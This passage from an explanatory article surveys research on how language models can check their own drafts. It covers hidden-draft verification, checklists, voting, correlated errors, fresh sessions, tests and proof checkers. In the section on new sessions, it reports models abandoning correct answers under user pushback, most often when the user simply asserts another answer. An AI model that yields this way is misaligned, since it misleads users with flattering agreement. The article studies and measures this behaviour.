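### Answering questions without sight of the draft

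A model that writes its own questions has no answer key to draw on. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to make such questions useful anyway. In its fullest form the method works like this:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the draft's factual claims.
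3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It compares each answer with the draft and notes any contradictions.
5. It writes a final answer using the results.

Suppose someone asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers "Chicago" in a fresh prompt and omits her from the final list.

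Step 3 matters most because a model that can see its draft tends to repeat the draft's claims, including the mistaken ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by comparing several versions of the method on Llama 65B. In the simplest, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt with the draft in view. In another, it answered all the questions together without seeing the draft, and in a third, it answered each question in a separate prompt. For biographies, they also added the explicit comparison in step 4.

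| | Correct names, lists by city | Correct names, lists by category | Supported facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Draft visible | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Draft hidden, questions together | 36% | 21% | – |
| Draft hidden, questions separate | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Separate questions and explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. Separating the questions slightly lowered one score on the lists and slightly raised the other. The explicit comparison produced the largest single gain on biographies, perhaps because a model can answer a question correctly without detecting that the answer contradicts its draft.

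The method improves accuracy partly by deleting content, some of it correct. In the version that did best on the city lists, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct content. Multiplying the published averages gives roughly 9.3 supported facts per biography before verification and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

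Question wording also mattered, mainly when the draft was hidden from the model. On the category lists, 22 percent of names were correct with open questions such as "Where was she born?", 19 percent with yes-or-no questions, and 16 percent with a fixed template ("Does X answer the question?"). With the draft visible, the figures were 15, 15 and 13 percent. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to confirm whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained, whether right or wrong. With only 55 category questions, some of these differences may be due to chance.

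Llama 65B is a 2023 model with no special training in following instructions, so the size of these gains is now mostly of historical interest. But Tsui's later experiments with planted errors support the reason for hiding the draft, since models corrected a mistake less often when it appeared in their own text.

Hiding the draft from the model can't supply missing knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification relies on the model's existing knowledge, so it may confirm a wrong answer in a specialised field such as engineering.

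For the manager's question, the new prompt should leave out the draft but keep the manager's original message, which contains the facts. It should also use the question "What changed for the team in March?" rather than "Did the software cause the improvement?", because the second repeats the draft's conclusion.

### Checklists that a model writes

Chain-of-Verification questions test individual facts, but a model can also write criteria for the answer as a whole. In TICK (Cook et al., 2024), a model writes two to eight yes-or-no questions for each task, scores answers against them, and can use the results to revise its own answers. Cook et al. found that these checklists brought a judge model's scores closer to people's.

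*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) investigated when checklists help. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, one of which used TICK's prompt. Eight judge models then used the checklists to choose the better of two answers (885 pairs) and to score single answers from 1 to 5 (250 answers).

Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist when choosing between answers, but every judge did worst with one of the checklists when scoring single answers. No method of writing checklists was best throughout. Having GPT-4o critique and rewrite its own checklist produced the best results for some judges, but the worst for GPT-4o itself when it compared pairs.

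Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists selectively. They ran each judgment ten times without a checklist and added one only where the ten verdicts disagreed. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in the pairwise task, but made no significant difference in the scoring task. A similar rule might work for self-review, where a model would answer the question several times and run the checklist only when its answers differ, but this would miss any mistake that all the answers share.

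One method of writing checklists included the expected answer in the items. If the problem was to find the derivative of 2*x*² + 5*x*, an item might be "Does the response simplify the derivative to 4*x* + 5?" This method worked best for GPT-4o on both tasks. But if the model gets the derivative wrong while writing the checklist, a correct answer will fail it.

When a checklist lowered a judge model's agreement with human scores, about 40 percent of its items contributed to the drop, usually by a small amount each. Many of these items looked sensible and matched criteria that people had written, so flaws in the human scores may explain part of the disagreement. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another on the scoring task, so the experiments measure agreement with a noisy standard. The results suggest that a model can write usable criteria, but they don't show that it can use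 those criteria to fix its own draft, because the judges scored other models' answers.

### One question per item

An ambiguous checklist item can produce disagreement even when everyone has read the same text. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) studied a 21-item checklist for statistical studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. Five models and a human expert applied it to published papers.

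One checklist item was whether a paper reported the number of people in each group "for all models tested", meaning all the statistical models its authors had tried. The language models often answered yes after finding the numbers for one or two, while the expert answered no because the rest were missing. The researchers split the item into two, one about the final statistical model and one about all of them. They also replaced vague wording with concrete examples and removed questions that depended on the answer to another question.

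Agreement among the six raters rose from 0.41 to about 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that improvement came from deleting difficult items. One of the four deleted items asked whether the paper plotted the results for every model, and the language models had matched the expert on it only about 10 percent of the time. The published result does not separate the benefit of better wording from that of an easier checklist.

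A critique prompt can easily have the same fault. "Did the answer consider other explanations and rule them out?" contains two questions. If the draft mentions that fewer customers may have written in but never checks the message counts, one reviewer will say yes and another no.

Checklist items worded as single questions can still be asked together in one prompt. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had models apply a 60-item checklist to therapy transcripts, either all at once or in ten groups of six, and compared the results with expert ratings of 30 sessions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on items the therapist met and its accuracy on items the therapist missed, so guessing scores 50 percent. In these runs, the models quoted evidence before each rating.

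| | All 60 items at once | Ten groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 61% |

Splitting the list helped one model a great deal and the other two not at all. Asking for evidence before the rating raised Gemma 4 26B from 55 to 69 percent on the full list but lowered the smaller Gemma from 67 to 65. Adding a round of critique and revision reduced Qwen's best result from 72 to 65 percent and raised Gemma 4 26B's full-list result from 69 to 71.

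These are small models that people can run on their own machines, which matters when transcripts are confidential. A larger model might handle 60 items at once. The results are a reason to test both arrangements before paying for ten calls instead of one.

### Peer-review checklists: less variation, some bias

A fixed list can also make reviews more consistent. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied conference papers whose outcomes depended partly on which reviewers they got. Using reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, they estimate that one reviewer raised about 6 percent of the issues that the whole reviewer pool would eventually have raised. They also estimate that the papers themselves refuted 18 percent of the reviewers' concrete criticisms.

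To build a checklist, the researchers used a model to split past reviews into separate criticisms and kept those that a reader could verify from the reviewed paper. They then grouped similar criticisms and turned each group into a question. Broad groups give a short list of general questions, such as whether a paper compares its method with good alternatives, while narrow groups give a long list that includes questions about particular datasets.

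To choose between these, they calculated how often two reviewers of the same paper raised the same item, then subtracted how often two reviewers of different papers did. This penalises items general enough to apply to almost any paper. A list of 100 items scored best.

Most of the testing used simulated reviewers. The researchers measured how far a committee's average score fell from the average of a large pool of reviewers working without a checklist. For a committee of *N* reviewers, the expected squared error is

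variance / *N* + bias².

For the NeurIPS papers, the 100-item checklist cut a single reviewer's error from 0.82 to 0.21 and a four-member committee's from 0.21 to 0.10. These figures imply that the checklist cut the variance (how much individual reviewers differ) from 0.82 to about 0.15, but also shifted the reviewers' average, adding a squared bias of about 0.06. Adding reviewers reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias, so committees without the checklist matched those with it at about ten members. The conference's official checklist reduced the variance just as much but added more bias.

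The size of the reduction depends partly on the study's design. Each simulated reviewer without a checklist concentrated on one of 49 topics, which made large disagreements likely. A model reviewing its own draft has no such restriction, so its repeated reviews may differ less even without a checklist. The study also measured bias against the opinions of other simulated reviewers. A checklist would therefore count as biased if it led every reviewer to notice a real flaw that most of those other reviewers had missed.

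A small study with people found a similar result. Twenty participants ranked sets of three papers, and the share of pairs they ordered differently from the conference fell from 48 to 22 percent when they used the checklist. A model had already filled in the checklist, so participants saw its findings as well as the questions.

Longer lists found fewer problems. Liu and colleagues took 32 points that human reviewers had raised about 16 papers and counted how many a model found using lists of different lengths:

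| Items on the list | Points found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 31 of 32 |
| 100 | 30 of 32 |
| 500 | 22 of 32 |
| 1,000 | 18 of 32 |
| 6,000 | 7 of 32 |

The longer lists were also narrower, so the results can't show whether length or narrowness caused the harm. Either way, specific questions help when they fit the draft under review, but not when they ask about, for example, a dataset that some other paper used.

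### False alarms

*MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flawed questions and images, reports that models with higher detection rates can also raise more false alarms on valid ones. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) shows why detection rates alone are a poor guide. It uses a checklist to find faulty reasoning in studies of climate policy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, caught 95 percent of the flaws that researchers had written into the text, while GPT-4o caught 89 percent. But the models differed substantially in how often they flagged the clean versions.

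The main version of this checklist caught 86 to 91 percent of the flaws written into the text but only 45 percent of those created by leaving something out. In the cases it missed, the answer was usually "unknown". A checklist should therefore include "the draft does not address this" as a separate answer and define when that counts as a fault.

The same checklist can reduce one model's false alarms and increase another's. *MARQ* (2026) describes a tool that has models check engineering requirements against named criteria, with added guidance from systems engineering. For the criterion that a requirement must be necessary, the tool cut Gemma 3 12B's median false alarm rate from 83 percent to zero but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 25 to 67 percent. False alarms also vary between criteria. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reports that a model without such a tool often wrongly flagged requirements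 for breaking format rules but almost never wrongly called one incorrect.

A checklist is worth testing on drafts known to be correct before anyone relies on it. Even a few such drafts can reveal a large problem. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 7 of 15 correct database queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 5, and o3-mini flagged none.

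For open-ended work, deciding what counts as a false alarm takes judgment. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examines 100 of its system's criticisms of scientific papers, all of which a judge model had failed to match to a reference list of limitations. The researchers judged 67 of them to be reasonable points that were either more detailed than the list or missing from it. They judged only 13 plainly incorrect. The researchers were assessing their own system, but the result suggests that not every unlisted objection should be counted as a mistake.

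### Prompts that demand exactly three flaws

Some prompts require a set number of criticisms. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 draft a software project plan, "identify exactly 3 potential inaccuracies, vague statements, or missed requirements", and then revise the plan. They fixed the number so that the model could not return an empty critique.

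Empty critiques are a problem. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved nearly all of its maths answers, including many wrong ones. A quota of three objections makes the model raise three even when its answer has fewer flaws.

Suppose a model reviews 100 drafts, of which 70 have no flaws, 20 have one and 10 have three. With a quota of three objections per draft, the model raises 300 objections, but the drafts contain only 50 flaws, so at least 250 of the objections are false. If the model acts on them, it will change many drafts that were already right. For a strong model, the harm from breaking even a small share of correct drafts can outweigh the benefit of the errors it fixes. The quota also makes the model stop at three objections when a draft has five flaws.

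The same GPT-5 model judged the revised plan better than the draft in 10 out of 10 trials. An earlier method without a critique, which generated new plans until two in a row were similar, had won 75 of 100 trials. Even if the true rate were 75 percent, ten wins in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time. All the trials used the same task. Freeman and colleagues did not check whether the flaws the model listed were real, and they acknowledge that all three may have been matters of style.

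A quota probably does less harm to a project plan than to a maths answer. A correct calculation has nothing to fix, but almost any long plan has three things that could be clearer or more complete, and improving them rarely makes the plan wrong.

Requiring the model to show its checks is a safer way to prevent empty reviews. The prompt can ask the model to answer every item and quote the draft or the source material each time, and can say that "no problem found" is a complete answer. This makes a careless review easy to spot without pushing the model to invent objections.

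### A checklist for the reply-time draft

For the manager's question, a review along these lines might go as follows. The model first receives the manager's message without the draft and answers four questions:

1. What was happening to reply times before March?
2. How many messages did the team receive each month?
3. Did the number of staff change?
4. What happened to reply times in teams without the software?

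The model answers each question by quoting the relevant figure or writing "not stated". It then receives the draft and marks each answer as contradicting the draft, exposing a gap that affects the conclusion, or raising no problem. It revises the draft only to fix the contradictions and gaps it marked, and returns the draft unchanged if it found none.

The evidence is strongest for making the questions specific, although the RefineBench gains came partly from giving the model the answers. Direct comparisons support hiding the draft, but they used an old model. Raters agreed more with single-question items, but that doesn't mean their ratings were correct. The case for allowing the model to report no problems rests mainly on arithmetic about false alarms. Trying both is the best way to decide whether to ask the four questions together or separately, since the results differ between models.

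The list also depends on someone thinking of the right questions. If reply times fell because the company changed how it measures them, the reviewer could answer all four questions accurately and still miss the explanation.

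## Separate reviewers, outside checks and combined judgments

A checklist gives one reviewer more to do. The alternatives are to combine several judgments, bring in a separate reviewer, or test the draft against something that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

### Consistent probabilities and averages

After the 50-analyst experiment, the researchers also tried to improve the analysts' answers with arithmetic. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes to add up to 100 percent. For example, if an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, a total of 120, subtracting 5 from each would give 15, 25, 35 and 25, which total 100. This adjustment keeps the ranking of the tribes the same and doesn't involve looking at the evidence again.

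The second step was to average the corrected probabilities across analysts. Say the right probability for a tribe is 46 percent and two analysts give 60 and 30. They are wrong by 14 and 16 points, but their average, 45, is wrong by only 1. If they give 60 and 70 instead, both are too high, and their average, 65, is wrong by 19 points, which is no better on average than picking one of the two at random.

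| | Average error in the four probabilities |
|---|---|
| Analysts without ACH | 0.21 |
| Analysts with ACH | 0.26 |
| All 50 analysts | 0.23 |
| All 50, made to add up to 100 percent | 0.15 |
| The same, averaged across all 50 | 0.09 |
| 25 percent for every tribe | 0.14 |

The arithmetic reduced error by 61 percent, while Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) either had no effect or increased error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few analysts.

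The last row, which follows from the correct probabilities, shows that someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25 percent would have done slightly better than the typical analyst after correction. Making the numbers consistent mostly removed impossible totals. Averaging did more, because it also improved the ranking of the tribes as the group grew. When the researchers averaged random numbers instead, the ranking did not improve.

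ACH may make averaging less effective. Karvetski and Mandel mention an earlier experiment in which people judged hypotheses before and after using it. The averaged judgments were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap widened as the researchers averaged more people's judgments. Perhaps the method pushes everyone's judgments in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out.

A third kind of arithmetic, recalibration, requires a record of past outcomes. If the events that a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen 85 percent of the time, a reader can treat that forecaster's next 70 percent as 85 percent. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious in this way, and that moving the forecasts away from 50 percent removed much of the bias.

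### A second estimate from the same person

A person working alone can also average several of their own estimates. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half were then told to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The others just gave a second estimate.

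Averaging the two answers reduced the error by 4.1 percent in the first group and 0.3 percent in the second. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1 percent.

The second estimates in the first group were not reliably better than the first ones, so the gain came from combining them. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, averaging it with any second estimate between 70 and 110 gives a better answer than the first estimate alone. A second estimate can therefore be much worse than the first and still help, if it errs in the other direction. Self-review normally keeps only the revised answer, but for numerical answers this result suggests averaging the draft and the revision.

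Researchers dispute the size of the effect. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data. Students who were just asked to estimate again had repeated their first answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for those given special instructions. On a measure that repeats did not affect, the special instructions had no advantage. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, defended their measure but accepted that the advantage depends on the measure used. Both sides agree that averaging two estimates from one person improves accuracy.

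One of the four instructions, to say whether the first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine preregistered studies in which 8,465 people guessed such things as the share of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Some were given this instruction before guessing again. In the first five studies, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 47 to 55 percent of the time without the instruction and 46 to 50 percent of the time with it. The instruction led more people to move further from the midpoint, although about three quarters of first guesses were already too extreme. It helped on questions whose correct answers were extreme.

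Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* recommends that people get a second opinion from themselves by imagining how a friend they disagree with would answer. It warns, however, that averaging that answer with their own will probably make the estimate worse when the truth lies near a natural end point, such as 0 or 100 percent.

The largest data set comes from Dutch casinos, where visitors made 1.2 million guesses about how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found that averaging five or ten guesses from one person improved accuracy less than averaging one guess each from two people. Averaging two guesses from the same person cut the squared error by 16 to 18 percent if the guesses were made at the same moment, and by about 30 percent if they were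 made more than five weeks apart.

Their explanation divides each guess's error into three parts: a bias that everyone shares, a bias peculiar to the person, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging different people's guesses also removes the personal biases, whose variance was about twice that of the noise. With that ratio, and setting aside any learning between guesses, unlimited guesses from one person are worth

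1 + (variance of noise / variance of personal bias) = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 people.

Neither kind of averaging removes the shared bias. In 2015 the combined guess from more than 400,000 entries was 86 percent too high.

### A vote among three reviewers

The same reasoning applies when reviewers vote on whether a draft is right. Suppose three reviewers each judge 80 percent of drafts correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is correct when all three are, or when exactly two are:

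0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6 percent.

Now suppose that 15 of every 100 drafts contain something that misleads all three reviewers. Each reviewer still makes 20 errors per 100 drafts, but only 5 are independent, and those fall among the other 85 drafts. The vote is then correct 84.2 percent of the time.

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Very many reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | close to 100% |
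| 15 of every 20 errors shared | 80% | 84.2% | close to 85% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As a committee grows, its error rate settles at the share of cases in which whatever its members have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a committee is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. With *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

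*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The three reviewers who share most of their errors have a correlation of about 0.7, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviewers.

### Copies of one model

Voting across repeated runs of the same model improved accuracy in several of the experiments on debate because it removes mistakes that come from randomness in the output. It doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

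Some models give nearly the same answers each time they are run. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs produced about the same errors as using one.

Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each run of the experiment. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48 percent of the time even when at least 80 percent of its answers agreed. The figure for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was 36 percent. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate overall than GPT-4.1 mini, but it gave the same answer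 more often.

These models date from 2025, and a model that gets nearly everything right will also be right when it agrees with itself. Agreement correlated with accuracy in every comparison Ding made, at between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement is a reasonable way to choose which answers to check further, but a poor reason to leave the others unchecked.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to make runs produce different mistakes on competition maths by giving each one a different method, such as "try small cases first" or "work backwards". At an error correlation of 0.3, the paper's illustrative figure, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones. The failed attempt is discouraging for critique protocols, because running one model as a devil's advocate, a premortem writer and an ACH analyst relies on the same idea.

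### Panels of different models

Models from different companies share much of their training data and make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

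Two 2026 papers also found that combining models' votes did not meaningfully beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that a panel of nine judge models was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

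A vote can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best for the task. But anyone who has tested the models on similar questions should usually prefer the best one to the panel.

Shared errors also affect review by a single second model. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models. A weak reviewer will therefore object to some of a strong model's right answers, which can lead the strong model to replace them with wrong ones.

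Requiring more than a simple majority before changing a draft can limit that damage. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10 percent of correct drafts, independently of the others, all three will object to one correct draft in a thousand. If all three share 7 of every 10 false alarms, they will all object to at least 7 percent of correct drafts. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks, shows that shared errors can change the best voting threshold. The best threshold also depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

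### A new session

The same model can act as a separate reviewer in a new session. Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation and some of the pressures it creates, including leniency towards the model's own text and the tendency to give in when a user objects.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured the second of these in eight models. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers, and presented one model with the other's answer in several ways. In the first, the model was given the question and both answers in a new session and chose between them. In the others, a user replied to the model's original answer with the other model's answer, sometimes with full reasoning and sometimes as a bare assertion.

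| How the rival answer appeared | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, new session | 55.7% | 31.1% | +24.6 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | +22.0 |
| Reply with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | +21.1 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | +17.1 |

The new session corrected the fewest wrong answers of the four methods, but it had the best overall result because it made far fewer right answers wrong. Flat assertion was the most persuasive method and had the smallest difference between answers corrected and answers made wrong.

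Accuracy rose by about 12 points, half the difference of 24.6, because only about half the original answers were right. At those rates, the side-by-side comparison helps only if fewer than about 64 percent of the disputed answers were originally right. The test conditions were also favorable, since the rival answer was always correct when the original was wrong, whereas in ordinary use both may be wrong.

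Kim and Khashabi changed several things at once, including the session, the order of the answers and the presence of a user, so their results cannot show which change mattered. One of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, was more likely to switch in the side-by-side comparison than in reply to a user. Still, the procedure is easy to copy. The customer support manager could ask the same question in two sessions and give both answers, unlabelled, to a third session.

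### A second pass over coded text

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, used a separate critique call in a practical task. GPT-4o read 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, and marked whether each email used any of six kinds of argument about a project. The model applied some labels far too often. When a researcher checked 60 emails it had labelled as discussing mentors' involvement, 32 of the labels were wrong.

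The researcher sorted the errors into two types. Either the model had ignored part of the label's definition, or it had labelled an email whose writer debated whether a criterion mattered without using it to judge the project. The team then wrote a critique prompt describing both types. In a second call, GPT-4o reread each labelled email with the reasons from the first call, and could remove a label only if none of those reasons held up.

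The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 60 checked emails per label. F1 combines the share of applied labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model applied. A perfect score is 1.

| Label | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market appeal | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
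| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Few self-review experiments correct so many errors for each one they introduce. The review covered only labels the model had applied, where errors were common, and it used a narrow rule for overturning them. It could not find labels the first pass had missed.

The estimated gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same checked emails to write the critique prompt and to help estimate its effect. They also did not test whether adding the two error descriptions to the first prompt would have worked as well. People had found the errors by reading hundreds of emails, and the critique call applied their findings at scale, much like an expert's checklist.

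### Tests, sources and proof checkers

On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but voting could not identify the right answer. External feedback can sometimes help identify it.

A unit test, for example, runs code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. If the manager's model wrote a function to calculate percentage changes, a test could check that it returns −20 for a fall from 50 to 40. Whether the code passes does not depend on how convincing it looks. If the test is accurate and the model revises only code that fails, the break rate stays at zero.

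A reliable check also makes repeated attempts much more valuable. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts will include at least one success 65 percent of the time, and the check will identify it, whereas a majority vote would usually miss it.

Tests only cover what someone thought to test. If a model misunderstands a request, the code and tests it writes may both contain the misunderstanding. The percentage function could also pass every test even if the report that uses it wrongly credits the software for faster replies.

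Retrieval searches for documents and gives them to the model, supplying facts it lacked. It could find the monthly message counts that the manager forgot to include. But documents can be wrong or out of date, and the model must still interpret them, so retrieval relies more on judgment than a test does.

Proof checkers leave the least to a reviewer's judgment. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. No person could review that much text, and a self-critique by Claude would have been weak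 evidence that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean would have rejected an invalid step whether a person or a model wrote it, no matter how sure the author was. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. Confirming this takes expertise, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

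### Questions with no such check

No program can check whether the new software made the support team faster, but parts of the answer can be checked. A calculator can confirm the 20 percent, and the team's records can show how many messages arrived and how many people were working. Checking these first leaves less to judgment.

For that question, the manager could ask for the probability of each explanation in several new sessions, make each set add up to 100 percent, and average them. If the probabilities for the software explanation are 80, 60 and 70 percent in three sessions, the average is 70. Averaging would reduce random variation, as it did for the analysts. It would not help if the model missed a change in how the company measures reply times in every session. A colleague who was working there when that change happened is more likely to catch it than a fourth session or a second model,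 because the colleague has information the models lack.

Some answers can be checked later. A manager who records the model's probabilities can compare them with what happens and recalibrate future ones. The manager can also create a check if other teams are due to receive the software. Randomly choosing which teams get it first would provide the comparison that the first draft lacked.

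## Telling better reviews from better-looking ones

When no test or proof checker can settle whether an answer is right, people often evaluate a review by reading it or having a judge model score it. A protocol changes how the review looks even if it changes nothing else. The critique gets longer, has a heading for each step, and states objections and replies. All of this looks like careful work, which is how structured techniques gained their face validity.

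One review of the customer support draft says only, "There is no comparison with other teams, so remove the claim that the software cut reply times." Another has five headed paragraphs on assumptions, alternatives and missing facts, and ends by advising the manager to interpret the figures with caution. The first is more useful because it names the fault and the change needed, but many readers would call the second more thorough.

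### Longer reviews get better ratings

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested how a review's length affects its rating at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They padded ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 researchers to rate either an original review or its padded version from 1 to 7.

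The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Padding raised ratings most for whether a review covered everything it should, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It also raised ratings for how well the review supported its criticisms by 0.31 points, although the padding contained no new support.

Reviews by AI systems can earn similar praise. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track of a large AI conference and critiqued its own reviews before sending them. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated these reviews as more thorough than human ones and better at identifying technical errors, but also as more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

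The survey recorded impressions, so it can't show how many real errors the system found. Biswas and colleagues therefore also planted errors in published papers, and their system caught more of them than a simple prompt did. In this case the better-looking reviews were also better in substance. But the system could also run code and search the web, so its self-critique may explain little of the difference.

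### Formal amplification

In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (September 2026), Yang, Thelwall and He tried to separate the form of a critique from its substance. They compared human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, with reviews by the open model Gemma3-27B. They gave the model either a standard prompt or an "expert" prompt that stressed the importance of the research, alternative explanations, and whether the evidence supported the claims.

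The researchers split every review into separate weaknesses and questions and had a model classify each one. A weakness scored 1 for argument depth if it was a bare claim, 2 if it cited evidence, 3 if it explained why the evidence mattered, 4 if it added further backing, and 5 if it dealt with a counterargument. These are the results for the 600 papers that received both kinds of model review:

| | Human reviewers | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
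|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about concepts, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Argument depth of weaknesses | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Complexity of questions | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that point to a specific improvement | 44% | 36% | 31% |

Yang and colleagues use the term "substantive convergence" when a prompt brings the model closer to human reviewers in what its critiques do. They use "formal amplification" when a prompt adds features that look expert, such as explicit reasons and deep-sounding questions, without bringing the model closer to human reviewers.

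The expert prompt made the model's reviews slightly more like human reviews in some respects, but it mostly amplified existing differences. It closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and human reviewers in how often they criticised a paper's concepts or significance. The model already exceeded the human reviewers on argument depth, and that gap grew more than sevenfold. The model also asked fewer questions that would help an author improve the paper.

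The study shows that a prompt can greatly increase the reasoning written out in a critique while changing what it criticizes much less. A protocol that asks for assumptions, evidence and counterarguments will probably have the same effect. This does not prove that the expert prompt made the reviews worse. Human reviews are not a definitive standard, the researchers did not test whether the weaknesses were real, and a criticism that comes with reasons is easier to check. The labels are also uncertain, because Gemma classified its own reviews and agreed only modestly with a human checker about which weaknesses contained reasoning.

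### What judge models reward

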